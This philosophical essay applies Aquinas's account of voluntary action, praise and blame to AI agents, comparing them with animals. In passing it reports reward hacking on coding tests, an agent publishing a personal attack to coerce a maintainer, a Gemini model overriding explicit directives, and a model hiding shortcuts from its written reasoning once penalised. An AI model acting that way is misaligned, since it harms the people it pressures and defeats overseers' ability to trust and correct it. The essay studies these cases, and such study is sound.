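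So a word that the model has not yet written can shape the words that lead up to it. This is closer to the model-based learner than to the model-free one. The evidence is more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the planned word and got a different line. But Aquinas's animal also wants to reach the goal it represents. The experiment's only evidence that the word "rabbit" attracts the model is that the line ends with it.

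In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) have designed a version of outcome devaluation for such models. Experimenters would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then make a reward worthless, either in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. There is some reason to expect language models to do well, since Schulz and Scheuber report that GPT-3, from 2020, already showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes.

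They warn that good behaviour would prove little, because simple tasks have many solutions. A language model's training text may also describe how people respond in such experiments, so its answers, unlike a rat's behaviour, could be extrapolations from that text. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that ascribe psychiatric or similar states to machines and found that none of those on text-trained models had tested and excluded this explanation. They would put more weight on silencing the internal pathway that links a cue directly to a response, and seeing whether the agent then becomes sensitive to the reward's value. The input stays the same, so extrapolation from it can't account for a change.

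This only works if the agent has separate components for habit and for goals, and it may not. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planning tasks inspired by experiments with rodents. The transformer stored intermediate results in memory and used them when it had to decide, a strategy that matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. The two learners at the levers therefore help define the question, but a real system may work like neither of them.

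### Predators without senses

Some of this uncertainty would matter less if we only wanted to know how dangerous such a system could be. Andy Mullins, a Thomist philosopher, argues this in *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes* (2025). Skynet is the military AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. People often dismiss the idea of such an AI because they think machines will never be self-aware. Mullins agrees that they won't be, but he thinks this is no reason to feel reassured.

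He imagines a planet where snakes have acquired behaviours seen in other animals, such as living in hierarchies, posting lookouts and hunting together. Some snakes flush people out while others wait in ambush, so people who flee what looks like a chance encounter end up in a canyon full of snakes. Eventually no humans are left. To do all this, the snakes needed only senses, appetites and the ability to learn, not the faculty of reason.

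Mullins then argues that engineers could reproduce what the snakes have. Sensors would register what an animal's senses apprehend, and learning algorithms would do what the brain does in forming habits, regulating fear and seeking out conditioned pleasures. He finds no philosophical obstacle to this, but he thinks nobody can build a rational machine, because on his reading of Aquinas a thing has reason only by participating in God's being, however complex its matter. On this view, an AI system could hunt like a predator but could never be a person.

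This is convincing as an argument about danger, but it requires only that machines act as though they had senses and appetites. The people in the canyon are no safer if the snakes feel no hunger. Mullins says that appetitive powers are "replicable in AI", but he also says that sensor-driven conditioning would "mimic" an animal's appetites, and he does not expect AI to become sentient. An imitation of appetite may be enough for a machine to act as a predator, but it wouldn't make the machine's acts imperfectly voluntary.

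Mullins's view of reason creates a further problem. He insists that rationality is "a state of being not a ticklist of sophisticated behaviours". Someone could say the same about sensing and wanting, in which case replacing senses with sensors would leave out what matters. Mullins could answer that, for Aquinas, an animal's powers depend entirely on bodily organs, unlike the human intellect, so the right arrangement of matter might be enough to produce them. That is a good answer, but Aquinas would consider matter arranged that way to be an animal.

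### Does a sensor sense, and is a reward desired?

The Thomist objection to Mullins's substitution has two parts, one about knowledge and one about appetite.

Light falling on a camera's chip leaves a pattern of electric charge, which a computer stores as numbers. A Thomist can say that this is one piece of matter changing another, like water soaking into a root, and that none of these changes is seeing, however many follow. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job in a system, will point out that light also changes the chemistry of a retina. The camera also seems to meet Aquinas's condition of receiving a form without becoming like the thing materially, since the stored numbers don't turn grey when the camera records a grey wolf.

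A photograph also stores a pattern, but it sees nothing, so the functionalist has to add that the pattern must do something for the system, such as guide its approach or retreat. In *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, De Haan stresses that, strictly speaking, the eye doesn't see, but the whole animal sees by means of its eye. The functionalist can agree and say that the robot, not its camera, perceives the wolf. The Thomist will then ask whether the robot is enough of a whole to perceive anything, which is again the question of whether an artifact has the unity of a substance.

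The other half of the objection seems harder to answer. The CoinRun agent still heads for the end of the level even if the rewards stop after training, so it would be odd to say that it wants a score.

Rats behave differently. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which rats became ill after drinking a sugar solution they had worked for. After a single illness, the rats often pressed the lever as much as before until they had tasted the solution again. Another psychologist, Robert Rescorla, found that rats pressed less even without the extra taste. To find out why the results differed, Balleine and colleagues made thirsty rats perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The illness immediately reduced the second action, which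 came just before the drink, but reduced the first only in rats that had tasted the sugar again.

So the value that guides at least some of a rat's behavior depends on the rat finding out how the food now tastes. The model-based learner's value for a pellet went from 10 to 0 because somebody changed it, which raises the question of what in the machine corresponds to tasting.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test for the "functional welfare axis", a pattern of activity inside language models that might play part of this role. Researchers can push this pattern in a positive or negative direction. In the test, they would let a model explore a maze and apply a push after each move. If the pattern works as a registered reward, the model should get better at the maze over the course of a conversation, with no further training. If the researchers then reversed the pushes, the model should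 start seeking what it had avoided. A positive result would mean that the model learns what to pursue from an internal signal, as the rat learns from a taste. It wouldn't establish that the signal feels good or bad.

A functionalist may reply that apprehending a goal doesn't require consciousness. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) separate agency from consciousness and argue that there is a realistic possibility that certain forms of planning, reasoning or action selection are sufficient for what they call robust agency. The same separation could apply to imperfect voluntariness, since Aquinas's definition mentions only an inner source and some knowledge of the end. Aquinas would probably have found this strange, because he took an animal's knowledge to consist of seeing, tasting, remembering and the like, and its appetite to include pleasure and pain. Attributing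 imperfect voluntariness to an unconscious agent would therefore extend his category, perhaps reasonably, rather than apply it.

### What would count as evidence

A functionalist would have the strongest case that a trained system apprehends its goal if the system changed its behaviour at the first opportunity when an outcome lost its value, and if its mistakes followed from its own inaccurate internal map. Altering the part of the system that represents the outcome should also change its behaviour in the predicted way. It would count against apprehension if the system kept working for a reward that had lost its value, if it did no better than an agent that moved at random, or if an untrained copy behaved the same way after only reading a description of the training.

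The functionalist also has to account for the ten-line program, which passes the devaluation test. One could accept that the program has a trace of apprehension, but it seems better to require that a system form its own categories from what it takes in and use them for more than one purpose. The program fails this requirement because its word "pellet" refers to pellets only because the programmer made it do so. But systems can meet the requirement to any degree, so the boundary between natural tendency and imperfect voluntariness would be gradual, whereas Aquinas thought it was sharp.

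A Thomist will give most of this evidence little weight and ask instead whether anything is good or bad *for* the system. A sheep perceives the wolf as dangerous to the sheep, but a maze agent trained to reach crosses is no worse off if it never reaches one. An animal can perceive more than its own advantage, since the bird that gathers straw is providing for its young, but the nest still serves the life of birds. By this standard, a robot that had to find its own energy and repair itself, and that learned to perceive things as helping or threatening this, would be better evidence than any amount of success in mazes.

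De Haan gives the Thomist another reason to take such a robot seriously. When a dog digs to get at a mole, he thinks, we observe its psychology in what it does, rather than inferring a hidden mind from its movements. It would then be awkward to say that a robot digging with the same flexibility showed no psychology at all. De Haan can reply that our psychological words begin with human life and extend most easily to creatures that live somewhat as we do, which is why we recognise an angry dog more readily than an angry fish. A language model in a grid of text lives nothing like us, though the self-repairing robot would be a less clear case.

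Heyes and Dickinson complain that claims about animals' beliefs and desires will not be credible until someone specifies when they would be wrong. It is also fair to ask anyone who denies that AI systems apprehend their goals what evidence would show that they do. A Thomist who would be persuaded by the self-repairing robot can answer, but one who would call it an aggregate whatever it did is relying entirely on the argument from unity, and no behavioural experiment could change that verdict.

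## Do AI agents that reason in language know their ends as ends?

Unlike a maze agent, an agent built on a language model can say what it is trying to do. If someone asks it to make a web page load faster, it will typically restate the goal, list possible causes of the delay, and propose trying the easiest fix first. This looks much more like Aquinas's deliberating human being than like his sheep. Perhaps such agents belong above the middle category.

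For Aquinas, an agent with perfect voluntariness knows its goal as a goal and how its acts serve that goal. It can therefore compare means, change its plan for a reason, or decide not to act. Current AI agents do things that resemble all three.

### Saying what the goal is

An agent that writes "my goal is to speed up this page" gives little evidence that it knows its end as an end, since a sticker on a machine could carry the same words. Being able to tell the goal apart from things that normally go with it is better evidence. Programmers check their code with automatic tests, for example, and an agent can make a failing test pass either by repairing the program or by adding a line that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Engineers call the shortcut *reward hacking*, because the agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

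Language models can usually explain what is wrong with such a shortcut, so they seem to represent the difference between passing a test and having a program that works. They sometimes take the shortcut anyway, but they may still understand the difference, just as a student who cheats in an exam may know what exams are for.

De Haan assumes in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* that only an agent that meets something like Aquinas's criteria for rational and voluntary agency can be competent in a language. Anyone who shares this view must either deny that language models are competent in language or grant that they meet the criteria. A Thomist will probably deny that they are competent, arguing that a model produces the right sentences without understanding them. That may be correct, but then no sentence a model writes can count as evidence that it knows its end.

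### Comparing means

An agent has to make inferences to compare means to an end, and in 2025 the AI Research Group doubted that language models could do this. Scherz and Green quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2024 that these models "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences" and would probably struggle with abstract ideas. They also follow Erik Larson, a writer on AI, who argues that computers will never understand anything without abduction, which is reasoning from data to a hypothesis. Elsewhere they say that AI can only recombine patterns it has learned.

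The claim about inference was already out of date when the group published it. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. The contest requires full proofs, which the models wrote in ordinary mathematical prose.

A proof is a chain of inferences, and the models can't simply have copied these proofs from their training text, because the problems were new. Human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, so calling the proofs a remix wouldn't set the models apart. Proving something also requires choosing intermediate results because the conclusion needs them, which is at least the outward form of ordering means to an end. Aquinas himself draws this parallel when he says, in a passage that Scherz and Green quote, that ends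 play the part in action that first principles play in theory.

A defender of the group could appeal to another of its distinctions, between art and prudence, but perfect voluntariness doesn't require prudence. For Aquinas, art is skill in making things, while prudence is right reason about how to act. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is a better craftsman than one who makes it by accident, but someone who does wrong on purpose is less prudent than someone who does it by accident. Mathematical results don't show whether a model has prudence, so a model could have a great deal of skill without it. But a swindler who plans a fraud carefully also lacks prudence in Aquinas's sense, and he still knows his end as an end.

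### Changing the plan and holding back

Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that changed its approach after a setback. The agent, running on software called OpenClaw, proposed a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer. According to Anthropic, it meant to coerce him into reversing the decision.

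If that account is right, the agent related means to end over a longer distance than any jay or ape in the experiments. The article could get the code accepted only by way of its readers, the maintainer's reputation and his wish to protect it. But the agent seems to have kept its goal fixed throughout. A human programmer might have asked whether the change was worth making, or whether getting it accepted mattered more than treating the maintainer decently. (Many human programmers would not have asked, of course, and one incident is poor evidence of what agents in general can do.)

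Holding back is harder to identify, because a thing can fail to act without holding back. In the question reproduced by New Advent, Aquinas distinguishes wanting not to read, which involves taking a position on reading, from merely not wanting to read, which is possible without ever having thought about it. We should therefore look for cases where an AI agent considers an act and declines it.

Language models routinely decline requests and give reasons, although Scherz and Green write that an AI system cannot "refuse a task it has been programmed to perform". Cyber Magazine (2026) reports a test in which a Gemini model put its own assessment above explicit directives and intervened in 19 of 20 runs.

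The group could reply that training produced these refusals, so the model is still doing what it was disposed to do. This is true, but a good upbringing can also dispose someone to refuse bribes, and Scherz and Green themselves point out that habits and character make people predictable without making them unfree. They would add that people form their characters partly through their own free choices, while a model has no part in choosing its training. That difference is real, but it concerns how the agent became able to refuse, not whether it can.

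### Does the written reasoning move the agent?

Much of this evidence consists of what agents write, which might have little to do with how they act. The reasoning a language model writes before acting can influence the act, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. But the reasoning might also be a commentary on a decision that the network reaches in some other way.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published alongside the model in October 2026 and quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the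 model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in the run and the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts.

| | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Total |
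|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |
| Late in the run | about 801 | about 459 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, the unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled while the mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Shortcuts therefore became more common overall when the model was discouraged from writing about them. They should have become rarer if the model took them because it wrote about them. So the model did not need to deliberate in writing to take at least some of these shortcuts.

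Cheng adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling its own written reasoning. The more easily a model can adjust that text, the less we can assume that the text records how the model reached its decision.

But the missing words don't prove that the model didn't deliberate. Aquinas places deliberation in the intellect, not in speech, so a thief who plans in silence still deliberates. Language models can also plan internally, as when one settles on a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. The silent shortcuts could therefore come from a weighing of means that the text leaves out, or from a habit that involves no weighing, and we can't tell which from Google's figures.

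Shortcuts are also a special case because they are often simple, whereas a long proof probably requires a model to write down intermediate steps and use them, since it can do only a limited amount of computation for each word. An experimenter could check whether the model uses these steps by altering one halfway through and letting the model continue. If the conclusion changes as the altered step implies, the written steps help produce it, but if the conclusion stays the same whatever the text now says, they don't.

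People also invent reasons after the fact. Aquinas doesn't need to deny this, since mastery requires only that people *can* act on conclusions they reach by reasoning. An AI agent would meet the same standard if its reasoning led it to act in some cases, even though it takes shortcuts in others without mentioning them.

### Does an AI agent ever settle its ends?

The AI Research Group also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how well a system reasons. Scherz and Green hold that for an AI system "the ends are never at stake, only the means". A route planner can choose among roads but can't decide to stay at home. They say human beings also choose particular ends for themselves, as when they make art, adopt children or go on hunger strike.

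This argument is awkward for a Thomist, because Aquinas also says that deliberation is about means. He argues that every inquiry has to take something for granted, and that practical inquiry takes the end for granted (*Summa* I-II q.14 a.2). He also holds that nobody can help willing happiness. He says that people naturally want to keep the good they have and to be sure of keeping it (I-II q.5 a.4), so human nature also determines some of what would count as happiness. If an unchosen end ruled out perfect voluntariness, no human act would be perfectly voluntary.

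Yet in the article on animals, Aquinas says that a man can deliberate "about the end and the means thereto". The two texts agree if an end in one inquiry can be a means in another. In Aquinas's example, a doctor at work takes health for granted as the end, but someone concerned with the good of the soul can ask whether health is worth pursuing in a particular case. Similarly, the hunger striker treats her own survival as one good among several. Scherz and Green accept this view, since they say that people deliberate about particular goods as means to an ultimate good that they don't choose.

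AI agents show the same structure, at least on the surface. An agent that has to speed up a web page may ask whether the owner wants speed for its own sake or wants fewer visitors to leave, and then suggest removing the page. It has treated the assigned goal as a means to something further. So the group can't argue that AI never questions a goal, only that the questioning stops at a different point.

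For Aquinas, human questioning stops only at goodness in general, so no particular good compels the will. Scherz and Green think an AI system's questioning stops much earlier, at the "value function" its developers optimised. They argue that human goods are too varied to convert into a single quantity and maximise.

This fits a chess program well but a language model less well, because what training rewards isn't necessarily what the trained system pursues, and because a language model can discuss almost anything people have ever called good. A functionalist could propose a behavioural test of openness, which checks whether, for every consideration that moves the agent, some other could outweigh it if the agent saw reason to let it. No particular good would always compel an agent that passed.

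A Thomist would say this test measures the wrong thing. A deer may leave grass for water, and water for safety, without any idea of goodness. The agent, unlike the deer, can say what grass, water and safety have in common, but the Thomist thinks saying it isn't enough.

### The argument from immaterial intellect

The Thomist case that no computer could be open to goodness in general runs roughly as follows.

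1. To will goodness as such, an agent has to understand what goodness is, apart from this or that good thing.
2. Whatever a body takes in, it takes in as something particular. A seal can press a triangle into wax, but it will be one triangle with sides of a certain length, never triangularity.
3. A power that understands what many things have in common, apart from any of them, therefore does not work through a bodily organ.
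4. A computer works only through its material parts. It therefore doesn't understand goodness as such, and has no will that could tend towards it.

Mullins defends a version of this, quoting Aquinas's statement that understanding is an activity "completely surpassing the range of bodily things". He holds that in this life every act of understanding needs a physical process to support it, so his view is consistent with the fact that a blow to the head can stop someone from thinking. He compares this to whistling, where the physical action is distinct from the whistler's appreciation of it.

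Mullins also mentions an objection from Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, who thinks that arguments of this kind conflate two sorts of immateriality. A thought can represent something universal without itself being immaterial. The word "triangle" on a page is a particular patch of ink, but it applies to every triangle. If ink can do this, then being material doesn't show that a thing can't represent goodness in general.

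Mullins replies that thought is immaterial in its operations, not in any structure or representation. This doesn't help much on its own, because Pasnau could ask why a material thing couldn't perform those operations. A better reply is that the ink applies to every triangle only because readers take it that way, whereas a thought needs no reader. The Thomist can then say that a language model is like the ink, since a proof it writes is about all triangles only because mathematicians read it that way.

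That reply works for ink, but a model isn't inert as ink is. Whether or not anyone is reading, it uses "triangle" in indefinitely many new contexts, draws correct conclusions from it, and corrects its own misuse of it. The Thomist can answer, as Aquinas did about consent, that one effect can have different causes, so a machine may get the right results without understanding. This keeps the argument consistent, but the conclusion then depends entirely on step 2, and no proof or plan an AI system produced could count against it.

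Mullins's claim that reason depends on the God who bestows it, and not on the complexity of what receives it, raises a different difficulty. If he is right, God might be able to give a rational soul to a computer, a possibility that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised in 1950. Aquinas would answer that a soul makes a living body the one thing that it is, so a computer would first have to be the right sort of body to receive one. To meet this difficulty, the argument from intellect has to be combined with the argument about unity.

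### Christian List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List, a philosopher in Munich, holds that anything that meets three conditions has free will. The account makes no claim about souls.

- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
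- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

We decide whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour includes them. List treats their inclusion as evidence of free will rather than its definition, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

List's account of control applies fairly directly to an agent that is clearing space on a computer and leaves one folder alone because its notes indicate that the folder holds the only backup. The agent has control in this sense if it would have deleted the folder without believing that it held the only backup, and would also spare the folder in similar situations where it had that belief. The electrical state of each chip is too detailed to explain why the agent spared the folder, since many different states would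 have produced the same result.

The condition about alternatives seems harder to meet, because a computer's present state may fix exactly what it does next. List replies, as he does about people, that what is possible depends on the level of description. The agent's goals and beliefs are compatible with many states of the machine, some of which would lead it to spare the folder and others to delete part of it. So more than one act is possible at the level of goals and beliefs, even if only one is possible at the level of circuits.

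Predictability is no obstacle either. List discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do nothing but stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. The same might be true of a model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon.

One could object that these conditions are too easy to meet, because a chess computer also "considers" moves and "chooses" the best. List excludes it because we can explain its behaviour at least as simply without mentioning choice. But he suggests that an AI system might qualify if it were so complex that we could only practicably explain it in terms of beliefs and goals. This appears to make free will depend on how good we are at explaining things, so a system might lose it when researchers learned to read its circuits. List's best defence is that circuit-level explanations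 wouldn't replace explanations by belief and desire, just as neuroscience hasn't replaced them for people.

For a Thomist, the bigger problem is that List's conditions for free will don't separate perfect from imperfect voluntariness. He lets an agent's evaluation of its options be anything from slow deliberation to fast instinct, and he thinks that great apes probably meet his conditions. Aquinas's wolf might meet them too, if its hunger, its memories and its view of the prey explain which way it runs. An AI agent could therefore have free will in List's sense and still act with only imperfect voluntariness in Aquinas's. List also doesn't require unity, since he argues that corporations, which are clearly aggregates, have free will.

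List's conditions make it plausible that some AI agents really choose. Perfect voluntariness also requires that the agent can examine its reasons for a choice and change the choice as a result. Agents that check their work and write that an earlier step was mistaken appear to do this, provided that the checking affects what they choose.

### Reasoning without sense or desire

If we put these agents next to a deer, they seem to have what it lacks and to lack what it has.

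| | Senses and feels | Wants things as good for itself | Compares means and gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | No |
| Deer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Yes, at least outwardly |

Aquinas's scale doesn't include the case in the bottom row. On his account, living things have higher powers only in addition to lower ones, and human reason depends on the senses for its material. The only exceptions are the angels, which he thought had intellect and will but no bodies or senses. But an AI agent isn't much like an angel. Aquinas's angels see at once what follows from what they know, whereas a language model may need thousands of words to reach a conclusion.

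An AI agent's lack of desire is a greater obstacle to calling its actions voluntary than its lack of senses. Aquinas thinks deliberation starts from an end that the agent already wants. A timetable lists the trains to Rome, but it isn't deliberating, because it doesn't want to go there. One could describe an AI agent as a very capable timetable. It works out what to do if someone wants a faster page, but only the person who asked wants one. On this description, it reasons about means and ends without having an end, so it acts with neither perfect voluntariness nor the deer's imperfect kind.

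The description is less convincing for an agent that keeps working for days, finds a way round obstacles and attacks a man who gets in its way, because a timetable does not respond when a train is cancelled. A functionalist will say that whatever keeps the agent pursuing its goal is its desire, even if it feels nothing. A Thomist can answer that Mullins's imagined predators would be just as persistent if they were machines without hunger, so persistence is a poor test of wanting.

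Aquinas thought that anything with reason has a will, so he could not grant that the hound at the crossroads makes even one inference. By the same principle, a model that really infers when it proves a theorem has a will, even though it lacks hunger and thirst. To avoid this conclusion, a Thomist has to maintain that the model infers nothing and only produces symbols in which mathematicians can follow an inference.

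## Can an imperfectly voluntary agent be praised, blamed or punished?

People treat AI systems a little like animals and a little like each other. They thank a chatbot for good advice and scold it for bad advice, while its developers reward some of its behaviour in training and may withdraw it if it does harm. Which of these responses make sense depends partly on where AI belongs on Aquinas's scale of voluntariness. In the article on animals, he says in one sentence that praise and blame follow only perfectly voluntary acts, and he gives his reasons fifteen questions later.

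### Defect and guilt

In New Advent's *Question 21. The consequences of human actions by reason of their goodness*, Aquinas says that praising or blaming people means *imputing* the goodness or badness of an act to them, or, roughly, counting it for or against them. This makes sense only if the act was in the agent's power, and he thinks agents have power over their acts through their will. Since a dog has no will, nobody can count a bite against it, however bad the bite was.

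But things can go wrong without anyone being guilty. Aquinas's word for an action that goes wrong is *peccatum*. The English version has "sin", but the word also covers nature's producing a deformed animal and a doctor's giving the wrong medicine, so "defect" is often clearer. He orders three terms from the broadest to the narrowest:

- **Evil** is the lack of a good in anything at all, such as a horse's blindness.
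- **Defect** is evil in an action, which fails to be properly ordered to its end, such as the horse's stumble.
- **Guilt** is defect in an action that was in the agent's power, such as the rider's cruelty in whipping the horse for stumbling.

An AI system's actions can clearly be defective. If an agent that is supposed to free some disk space deletes the only copy of someone's thesis, we can say its action has gone wrong without taking any view about its mind. But we need to know which end to measure the action by. For animals, Aquinas uses their natural inclination. For AI, we could use either what the engineers wanted or the disposition that training produced, and these can conflict. The robot that hides toys under the sofa is defective by the first standard but not by the second.

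Aquinas says that natural agents escape blame because what they do is "determinate". This reason doesn't suit animals very well if, as De Haan argues, they often have several courses open to them. A better reason would be that animals can't examine their own judgments. The correction matters for AI because a language model may answer the same question well one day and badly the next, and this variation alone doesn't make it to blame for the bad answer.

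An objector argues that nobody blames artists for making something bad, since they can make whatever they like. Aquinas replies that someone who bungles a work can be blamed *as an artist*, and someone who makes a bad work on purpose to deceive others can be blamed *as a man*. Most criticism of AI resembles the first kind of blame. A programmer can call a model's code clumsy, as she might call a colleague's, without accusing it of moral wrongdoing. Code that an agent has written only to cheat on an automatic test looks more like a case for the second kind, but whether it is depends on whether the agent knows what the test is for.

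Aquinas treats merit separately, as what others owe someone in return for help or harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an example from John Sullins, a philosopher of technology, that seems to give animals merit too. When a guide dog does its job well, people credit the dog as well as the trainer. Sullins uses this to argue that a breeder, a trainer, a user and a dog can share moral agency. But we can admire and encourage a dog without thinking that it chose well. The owner may also feel that she owes the dog a comfortable old age. Aquinas would probably call that kindness, not justice, and dog owners may see this as a weakness in his view.

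Aquinas holds that human beings can deserve reward or punishment even though God uses them as instruments, as a woodcutter uses an axe, because they also move themselves by free will. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent had free will, it could have merit or guilt even when people used it as a tool.

### Why punish an ox?

The Bible prescribes punishments for animals, which is puzzling if they bear no guilt. An objector in *Whether there is free choice in beasts* cites laws about an ox that gores and about animals that touch the mountain where God appears to Moses. Aquinas replies that these penalties are aimed at people and don't punish the animals for sinning. Such a penalty deprives the owner of his property, frightens others by its harshness, and teaches them through what it signifies.

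Medieval courts sometimes put animals on trial, a practice the philosopher Mark Rowlands dismisses as silly in IAI's *Animal Morality*. On Aquinas's account, killing a dangerous animal could serve a purpose, but putting it on trial to establish its guilt could not.

Another objector argues that animals must be free because rewards and threats work on them as they do on us. Aquinas agrees that they work on both, but says that a person can consider a reward or a threat and decide whether to give in to it. An animal responds in the same way to whatever strikes it in the same way. Training therefore has to change how things strike it, as the blows did for the beaten dog, and favours can do the same in the other direction. (The English translation obscures this by describing the animal as "struck by the passion of fear". The Latin says that it obeys *after blows*, out of fear.)

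Aquinas thinks training can give an animal habits only in a loose sense. In CCEL's *Whether there can be any habits*, he quotes Augustine's remark that fear of pain can keep even the wildest beasts from their greatest pleasures, and that once this becomes customary we call them tame. Aquinas accepts that human reason has produced a kind of habit in these animals, but strictly speaking, a habit is something its possessor can choose whether to use. A tame lion can't choose whether to act tame in the way that someone who knows Greek can choose whether to speak it.

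Scolding something is different from training it. In New Advent's *Question 76. Cursing*, Aquinas says that cursing means commanding or wishing evil on something. This is permissible if the evil is just, as when a judge sentences a criminal, or useful, as when someone wishes illness on a sinner so that he will reform or at least stop hurting people. One may curse irrational creatures for what they mean to human beings, as Job cursed the day of his birth. But to curse them "considered in themselves is idle and vain".

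Aquinas's reason is that good and evil, properly speaking, happen only to rational creatures. This is hard to reconcile with his example of the sheep, which perceives the wolf as bad for itself. He would do better to say that an irrational creature can suffer evil but can't deserve it. This would rule out cursing an animal as a matter of justice, but still let people restrain a dangerous bull because doing so is useful.

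### Held to account without being responsible

Dog owners may feel that this leaves something out. A dog that knows to keep off the sofa but climbs onto it as soon as its owner goes out seems to do something that a new puppy on the same sofa does not.

In *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, De Haan agrees that animals are not strictly responsible, because they lack mastery over their acts. But he says we do hold them accountable for misbehaving, which means acting against a routine or rule that they have learned and that we rightly expect them to follow. A dog trained to obey can therefore misbehave by disobeying.

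However, on De Haan's own account, animals follow rules without grasping them as rules. The dog therefore can't know that it has broken one, and "holding it accountable" may just mean correcting it. De Haan could answer that the dog and the puppy need different corrections. The puppy still has to learn the rule, whereas the dog has learned it but found the sofa more attractive, so the dog's owner should probably shut the door rather than teach the rule again. The same distinction is useful for AI, since a developer will want to know whether a model broke a rule it had never learned or one it usually keeps. But it only concerns why the behaviour went wrong, and gives no reason to think that the dog or the model deserves praise, blame or punishment.

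Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate accountability from responsibility much more radically. They argue that something can be a moral agent, and so a source of good or evil, without having free will, mental states or responsibility. It must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", which is roughly the set of features an observer chooses to look at. The observer then sets a threshold on those features, and an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. Floridi and Sanders apply this to animals and organisations as well as to software.

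Suppose a hospital's threshold is that its scheduling program must never postpone an urgent operation to make room for a routine one. The program schedules 9,999 operations correctly and gets one wrong. On this definition the program is evil, although the hospital would say only that it had a fault. Floridi and Sanders seem to have described what Aquinas calls defect and given it a moral name. They could reply that their approach lets people judge a harmful system, and do something about it, without first settling whether it has a mind. That is an advantage, but people can already do the same by calling the system defective.

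Rowlands's view lies between these two. Rowlands (2012) defines a *moral subject* as something that moral considerations motivate at least some of the time. A moral *agent* can also understand and evaluate what it is doing, which makes it responsible. His best-known example is a dog in Chile that ran into traffic and dragged an injured dog off the road. Delon's *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (2024) explains that, on Rowlands's theory, an emotion has moral content if some moral claim has to be true for the emotion to be appropriate. The rescuer's distress is appropriate only if the other dog's plight is bad, but the rescuer doesn't have to be able to think "this is bad". We can therefore call its motive good without holding it responsible. Schrynemakers notes that Rowlands thinks it absurd to punish animals to satisfy justice.

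Delon thinks Rowlands's position is unstable. Many philosophers hold that a creature's motives can be moral only if it has control over them, and that it has this control only if it can scrutinise them. Rowlands rejects this argument, partly because it leads to a regress. If scrutiny gives me control over a motive, it seems I need more scrutiny to control the scrutiny. But if he drops scrutiny as a condition for moral motives, it is unclear why he should keep it as a condition for responsibility. Delon appeals to "Quality of Will" theories, on which people are responsible for acts that express good or ill will towards others. A dog that acts from concern seems to express good will. So either such animals are more responsible than Rowlands admits, or their motives are less moral than he claims.

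Delon adds that getting this wrong can do harm. Experiments have found that people give less moral consideration to animals they perceive as harmful. Farmers already dislike wolves and might treat them worse if they came to see them as immoral.

The regress is also a problem for Aquinas, because he traces mastery to the ability to judge one's own judgment. He can reply that reason doesn't need a second power to supervise it, since it can reflect on any of its own acts, including its reflections. Reflection gives control because someone who examines the grounds of a judgment and finds them mistaken can judge differently. The Chilean dog can't ask whether its concern is misplaced. Aquinas could therefore accept that animals have kind motives and still deny that they are responsible. This position is easier for him than for Rowlands because Aquinas, unlike Rowlands, keeps the link between scrutiny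 and control.

These theories support different conclusions about AI. An agent built on a language model meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions fairly easily, but there is no clear evidence that it has the emotions Rowlands requires. By Rowlands's standard, it could be further from being a moral subject than the dog in Chile, even if it could write an excellent essay on cruelty.

### Rewards, retraining and reproaches

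Training a dog with rewards works through what the dog perceives and remembers, but a model need not take in its reward at all, because the reward is a score that only guides the procedure that adjusts the model. Training a model is in some ways more like breeding, because each adjustment yields a slightly different model, which behaves differently without remembering any reward.

Retraining also changes how a model responds without giving it a reason to change. This isn't strange if the model has only imperfect voluntariness, or none, since it couldn't assess a reason anyway. If its voluntariness is perfect, retraining looks more like changing a man's opinions with a drug than like persuading him. Parents also shape their children's characters long before the children can assess reasons, but they normally expect to give reasons later. A developer who thought a model could assess reasons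 would have some cause to give it reasons too.

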